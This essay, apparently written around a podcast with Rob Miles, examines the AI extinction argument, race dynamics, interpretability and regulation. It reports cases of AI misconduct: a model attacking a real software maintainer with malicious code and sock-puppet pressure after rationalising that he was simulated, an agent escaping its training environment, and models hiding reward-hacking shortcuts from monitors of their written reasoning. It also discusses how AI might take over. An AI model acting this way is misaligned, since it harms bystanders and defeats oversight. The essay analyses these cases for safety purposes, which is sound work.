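In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who runs the project into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

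Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. To find out how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, when the researchers asked it separately, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

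The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a planted character, although many human programmers use them. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training too strongly rewarded finishing the task, but they had no access to the training details.

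Other models behaved in similar ways. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked rarely or never, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so it isn't clear how much they had improved.

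The incident weakens Thorstad's appeal to GPT-4o's sensible answer, because a model can give the right answer and then act against it. It is also an example of a language model steering towards an outcome, in the behavioural sense, despite obstacles and despite evidence that should have stopped it.

Mythos 5's behaviour is much weaker evidence of stable goals. It was pursuing a target that AISI had given it, and the experiments did not test whether any goal outlasted the task. They also did not show it protecting itself from shutdown or changes to its values. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which reported a different kind of test earlier that year, found no confirmed sabotage of research by four leading models. Still, instrumental convergence doesn't depend on where a goal comes from, so a system that pursues a goal it was given too hard can also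 treat an uninvolved person as a means to it.

### Cooperation, changing values and open-endedness

Agents with different goals can also cooperate. An AI might need people to run power stations and make chips. Even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade by specialising in what it does best. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

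Bostrom replies that such cooperation lasts only as long as it serves the AI's goals. A system that wants more digits of pi may help people for years, but if it comes to expect that it can get more digits without them, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn". The economic argument has a similar gap, since gains from trade don't guarantee the weaker party a living wage and matter little if the stronger party can take what it wants. Cooperation would be more durable if an AI valued keeping its promises as an end in itself, but people would need a way to check that it did.

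Another objection is that human values are a poor standard because they have changed enormously, mostly in ways that people now welcome, so perhaps minds with different values would be worthy successors. Shapira attributes a view like this to the economist Robin Hanson. Miles doesn't understand it. He argues that if AI systems can copy themselves accurately, modify themselves and compete without restraint, then "everything that isn't growth and acquiring resources is a liability", including love, friendship and music. Systems that gave these up would gradually displace those that kept them. This prediction depends on unrestrained competition, which a dominant system or enforceable rules could prevent, but it is still an answer to the idea that values improve simply because they change.

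Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who appeared on the show in 2021, has a different view of how intelligence works. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, he and Joel Lehman argue that fixed objectives often prevent ambitious discoveries because the steps leading to them rarely resemble the result. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring, a picture of a car descended from one that looked like an alien's face, which anyone aiming for a car would have discarded. If Stanley is right, the most capable AI might be one that explores without a fixed objective, and a system that pursued only one objective would get stuck.

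That is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be obsessed with paperclips, but not a reason to expect it to be safe. Evolution is Stanley's own example of a search without a fixed objective, and it produced animals that pursue food and mates relentlessly, as well as humans, who have driven many other species extinct. An AI that explored without a fixed objective would also have a use for resources, and shutting it down would end its exploration.

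### Successors

Shapira and Miles discussed what would happen if developers managed to align an AI and it then wrote the program for a new one. The developers' training shaped the first AI's values, but nothing guarantees that those values will carry over to the second. In Miles's words, "you basically have the same alignment problem again", except that the first AI now has to solve it.

Goal preservation gives that AI a reason to try to align its successor, because a successor with different goals would work against the AI's own. Miles expects it to try but sees no guarantee that it will succeed, particularly if the people who aligned it did a "shoddy job". A careful system might decline to build a successor it couldn't align, but a less careful one, or a rival company, could go ahead. Miles also expects automated research to find designs that work better than language models, which would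 make much of what developers have learned about controlling language models irrelevant. Miles thinks that after several such generations, very few people would understand how the systems worked.

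## Whether people could prevent the outcome

The last premise of the extinction argument is that people will fail to prevent the catastrophe. Miles doesn't regard that as settled. He told Shapira in August 2025 that the danger is "very escapable", but that a civilisation can fail to solve a problem that is solvable in principle if it isn't organised enough.

### The race between developers

The episode spends about seven minutes on an AI arms race. The standard argument about such races applies even if nobody is reckless. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each go slowly, testing every system thoroughly before building the next, or go fast. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

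| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by going fast and only 3 by going slowly. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going slowly. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

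An expected penalty of more than 1 makes going slowly the better choice, because a developer always gains exactly 1 by going fast. If inspectors catch a violation with probability p and the fine is F, this requires pF > 1. A fine of 4, for example, works only if inspectors catch more than a quarter of violations. Better verification allows a smaller fine.

Liability works similarly, by making developers pay for the harm they cause. It is a poor deterrent to extinction, since nobody would be left to sue and a company can't pay more than it owns. It helps only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent extinction.

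Verification can work even without fines if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each goes slowly until it discovers that the other has gone fast, and then goes fast for good. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's, and let k be the number of rounds before a rival notices cheating. A developer who cheats gets 4 for k rounds and 2 from then on, while one who keeps the agreement gets 3 every round. Cheating brings no gain if δᵏ is at least ½. With δ = 0.9, the agreement holds if detection takes six rounds but not if it takes seven. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a developer who expects a single round's lead to decide the contest, because no later rounds would matter. A sudden intelligence explosion would therefore make cooperation harder.

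Fear can also change the payoffs. If developers thought that racing might well kill them, going fast alone might be worth 2.5 to them instead of 4. Each would then go slowly if it were sure the other would, and verification could provide that assurance. OpenAI's leaders describe similar preferences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the closed environment used for training. So a developer will sometimes slow down alone, which the table doesn't predict, though the table does include the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI reports.

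### Interpretability and deconfusion

Going slowly helps only if people use the extra time to learn how to make the systems safe. One way to do that is mechanistic interpretability, research into which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. When Anthropic strengthened a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, its model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

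Showing that a network has no dangerous goal is much harder than finding where it represents a bridge. Researchers would have to account for nearly everything the network does, including in situations they haven't tested, because the harmful computation might be in the part they haven't explained. Their methods would also have to work on whatever replaces today's language models. A partial method could still help, because one clear case of a model planning to deceive its developers might persuade the developers to stop.

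Deconfusion research tries to clarify concepts before anyone relies on them. Until Alan Turing gave an exact account of computation in 1936, mathematicians struggled to prove that no mechanical procedure could solve a given problem, because "mechanical procedure" had no agreed meaning. The word "goal" similarly lacks an agreed meaning today. A language model's target can change with each task, so a researcher searching the network for "its goal" may not know what would count as finding one. Deconfusion researchers would have to supply definitions that people can test on a real network, and specify what must stay the same when one system builds another.

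Engineers often succeed without this kind of clarity. They built useful steam engines decades before anyone worked out thermodynamics. But they could learn from boiler explosions, which killed only the people nearby. According to Shapira, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which popularised the term "deconfusion", has moved from technical research towards asking how civilisation should cope with a problem it may not solve in time. Miles thinks the problem is easier to solve than the institute does.

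The show notes from Machine Learning Street Talk then list two minutes on a "Moon landing analogy and AI alignment", but give no details of the analogy.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is far easier than decoding lists of numbers, but the text may leave out what determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined cases where a hint added to a question changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases.

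Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

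Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as finding that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which it didn't mention. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the model was behaving better.

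This was a small run that played no part in any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Written reasoning is still worth reading, especially if developers avoid training on it, but reasoning that shows no misbehaviour is weak evidence of good behaviour. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

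### Funding

More money for alignment research could shorten the delays that caution requires, making caution less of a sacrifice. But it can also speed up the AI race. For example, alignment researchers helped develop training on human feedback, the technique that turned language models into commercial chatbots.

Miles and Shapira disagree about where safety researchers should work. Miles wants some of them inside AI companies, where they can influence decisions. Shapira calls this "tractability washing", because their presence makes the companies look responsible and the problem look manageable. The researchers could have both effects, and which is larger probably depends on whether they can delay a release, since a safety team that can only advise does little to change a company's incentives.

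### Regulation

A law applies to every developer in a country at once, so a company willing to slow down alongside its rivals no longer has to trust them to do the same. Miles also compares the burden of proof for AI with that for a skyscraper. He points out that engineers planning a skyscraper need a coherent technical case that it will stand, and any remaining risk should come from possible mistakes in that case. They don't argue over whether the chance of its collapsing and killing everyone inside is 80% or 3%. Miles sees decent arguments that advanced AI will go catastrophically wrong, and only "weak and informal" ones that it will go well.

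Engineers can meet that standard for buildings because they have a mature theory of structures. Nobody could meet it for superintelligence today, so imposing it would amount to a ban. That may be the right policy for systems that could kill everyone, but it would be absurd for a spam filter, so regulators would have to decide which systems the standard covers.

Regulation could also concentrate power. Large companies can afford lawyers and inspections that would ruin small ones, and a government that decides who may build powerful AI might exempt its own army. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. However, an unregulated race could concentrate power even further if the winner gained a decisive lead.

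A delay would also mean that people lose some benefits, such as new treatments for disease, or receive them late. Suppose a year's delay caused a million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. That is a small reduction for anyone who thinks the risk is 10%. But the calculation assumes that the delay reduces the risk. If development moved to a country with looser rules, people would lose the benefits without becoming any safer. The case for regulation therefore depends more on international verification than on the exact value of the lost benefits.

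### Outside checks and shared limits

The leading laboratories did not stop when the 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Since then they have let outsiders examine some of their work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. The study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risks from AI agents inside these companies.

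In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so this reassurance will no longer hold as the models improve. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

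A deeper investigation followed the next month, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Such secrecy may be sensible, but it makes it harder for rivals to verify that a company is keeping an agreement.

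Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that every leading company give outside evaluators employee-level access, which he called the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", because METR has close social ties to the companies, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The November findings suggest that METR is more independent than this implies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Gyges is right about authority, however, because METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic but can't make the company stop.

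On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. It favours measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its loss is the average of −ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

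OpenAI had already published its own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as accepting that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. It also quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

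Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss by itself makes a poor limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and developers could game it. It also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, so a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. This is a serious drawback because rewarding results also teaches models to take shortcuts.

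The first limit in OpenAI's plan would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Google's accident shows how monitoring can appear to improve while getting worse, so the companies would need a test that doesn't rely on models' self-reports. OpenAI's post also doesn't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Until someone supplies those, the proposal leaves the payoffs in the table roughly unchanged.

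### Miles's estimate

Miles told Shapira that any P(doom) between 10% and 90% is defensible, and that anyone outside that range is overconfident. Most of his uncertainty is about what people will do. He expects humanity to be fine if it makes all the right choices and to be in terrible trouble if it ignores the problem. His views on the technical side are fairly stable, but he says his views on politics change with his blood sugar and how much he has slept.

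Two people could agree on every technical question and still give estimates at opposite ends of Miles's range because they disagree about how humanity will respond. Suppose the risk is 5% if humanity responds well and 90% if it doesn't, and let r be the probability that it responds well. Then P(doom) = 0.9 − 0.85r, which is 90% when r is zero and about 10% when r is 94%. People's beliefs about the risk can also change it. If everyone believed the risk was 99%, they would act, and it would no longer be 99%.

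That helps explain why Miles has become, in his words, "small p political". Technical questions still interest him most, but he suspects they are no longer the most useful to talk about. He has planned more videos that answer bad arguments for ignoring the risk. He likes the example of the millennium bug, which people remember as a fuss about nothing because programmers fixed the software in time. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because programmers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and each company gained by repairing its own systems whatever its competitors did.

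An estimated risk of 10% to 90% is enough to justify treating the problem as urgent, since even a 10% risk would be intolerable in an aircraft. But the range is too wide to determine how much to give up for safety when that depends on the size of the risk, and it doesn't show which policy would reduce the risk. Someone who doubts that training produces dangerous goals can also reasonably estimate less than 10%, and Miles would have to answer that doubt on its merits.
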